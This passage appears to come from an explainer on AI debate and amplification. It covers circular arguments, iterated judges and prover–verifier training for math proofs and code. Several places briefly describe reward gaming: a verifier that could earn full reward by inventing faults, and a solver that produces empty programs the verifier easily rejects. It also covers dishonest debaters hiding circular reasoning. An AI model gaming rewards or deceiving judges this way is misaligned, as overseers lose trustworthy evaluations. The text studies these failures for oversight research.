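A commenter worried that the same would happen with many other questions. If the debate is about whether one computer program ever stops running, Bob could overrule every helpful answer about that program, because the questions they answer would be a tiny fraction of the possible questions about all programs. The commenter also asked how to measure ε without knowing the true answers. One suggestion in reply was to give a sample of questions to larger, more expert teams with more time. Another was to raise ε until the debates stopped being useful, then lower it a little, which would set ε by what is practical rather than what is safe.

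### Circular arguments

Shah saw one advantage of debate over amplification, though he said he had barely thought about it. In the earlier example, Hugh uses 2 × 100 to work out 100 + 100, and vice versa. Suppose a chain of people do this, with a limit on its length, and the last person guesses 150. Everyone above passes 150 up the chain, and a longer chain doesn't help. If each person sees only one question, nobody notices that the reasoning is circular. A debate shows the judge the whole line of argument, so the honest debater can point out that a claim has come up before.

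A circular argument longer than the transcript could still escape notice. Shah hoped this would lead to a stalemate rather than a win for the dishonest debater, and that an honest debater could win by saying early that there wasn't enough time to settle the question. Another participant in the discussion proposed taking points from debaters whenever they insist on examining a claim further. An honest debater would give up points until she reached a claim she could prove, but a debater with a circular argument would keep losing them because he would never reach such a claim. If he refused to give up more points, the judge would ignore his claim.

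Iterated debate loses some of this advantage because a trained judge's verdict doesn't show the argument behind it. Suppose a debater supports claim A with claim B, and judge 1 accepts B. Judge 1 may have learned to accept B from debates in which B rested on A, and then no single transcript contains the whole circle. If the levels are strictly separate, the chain at least ends with a person. If one model judges at every level and keeps training on its own debates, its acceptance of A and its acceptance of B can end up supporting each other.

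*Synthesizing amplification and debate* describes a different combination, with no separate levels. Each debater is a human who can consult the model. The model learns from who wins and from how closely its own answers match those of the human it is helping. If every debate stops after one statement, the method is ordinary amplification, and longer debates make it more like pure debate.

A commenter doubted that the usual theory of debate would still apply with a human between the model and the game. Suppose a model advises someone playing rock-paper-scissors who plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. The model should then advise paper half the time, scissors a third of the time and rock a sixth of the time, although a perfect player would choose each equally often. The reply was that the procedure should end up close to amplification anyway, so the debate's exact equilibrium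 mattered less.

### Training provers and verifiers in turn

The closest thing to iterated debate in practice is training models to write and check mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) alternated between improving a verifier and improving a prover. Li and colleagues call this method debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

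Mathematicians made the first judgments, scoring a sample of proofs as 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor gaps, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its score. But it could earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing the faults, so mathematicians also graded its criticisms, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. When the meta-verifier's grades became part of the verifier's reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before.

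The prover then trained to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. As it improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and its proofs became training material for the next verifier. Shao and colleagues labelled these proofs as follows:

1. The current verifier examines each proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a fault, several runs of the meta-verifier vote on whether the fault is real.
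3. If enough of the harshest criticisms survive the vote, the proof receives their score.
4. If no fault survives, the proof receives a 1.
5. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to mathematicians.

This is an amplification step followed by distillation. The old verifier produces a label through many slow checks, and the new verifier learns to predict that label in one attempt. In the last two rounds, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

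The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. To get these results, the model kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. For each problem it fully solved, its proof passed all 64 checks.

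These scores are good evidence that a verifier can keep improving for a few rounds with labels from its own more careful work. They cover only the final model, so they don't show how much each round added or whether dozens more would help. The prover also didn't face an opponent that gained whenever the prover lost. And if the verifier misses a certain kind of mistake every time, a proof with that mistake receives a 1, and the next verifier learns that such proofs are correct.

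A later system shows that this kind of mistake can survive extensive checking. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a similar search with versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but trained the prover in a single stage of reinforcement learning instead of alternating. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It accepted a proof only if all 16 verifier judgments gave full marks. For other proofs, it used the average score to estimate how well it was doing.

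By the end of the contest, that estimate was about 32 points, two above the official score, and a separate panel of models agreed with it. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each. The overestimate is small, but both groups of models made it on the same problems. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a shared blind spot, which taking more votes from the same models would not remove.

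Other systems avoid drifting verdicts by using problems with known answers. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) trained a verifier, froze it, and then trained a second model to revise its solutions using the verifier's feedback. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. The success rate after the last revision rose by a relative 33%, and first attempts, made without feedback, also improved by about 30%.

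*V1* (2026) describes training a solver and a verifier together on programming problems, using test cases to decide which programs are correct. Even then, rewarding the verifier for recognising wrong programs can lead to a useless pattern in which the solver produces empty programs that the verifier easily recognises as wrong. Researchers can detect this with the test cases, but at the higher levels of iterated debate, developers would have no equivalent way to check answers and would need audits instead.

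Kenton and colleagues think that using each generation of models to judge the next is a natural way for AI development to proceed. Their experiment covers one such step, with a fixed judge. Researchers could test iterated debate directly by training a new judge on the verdicts from the experiment's debates, having it judge harder problems, and using the answer key only to measure whether mistakes grow from one level to the next.
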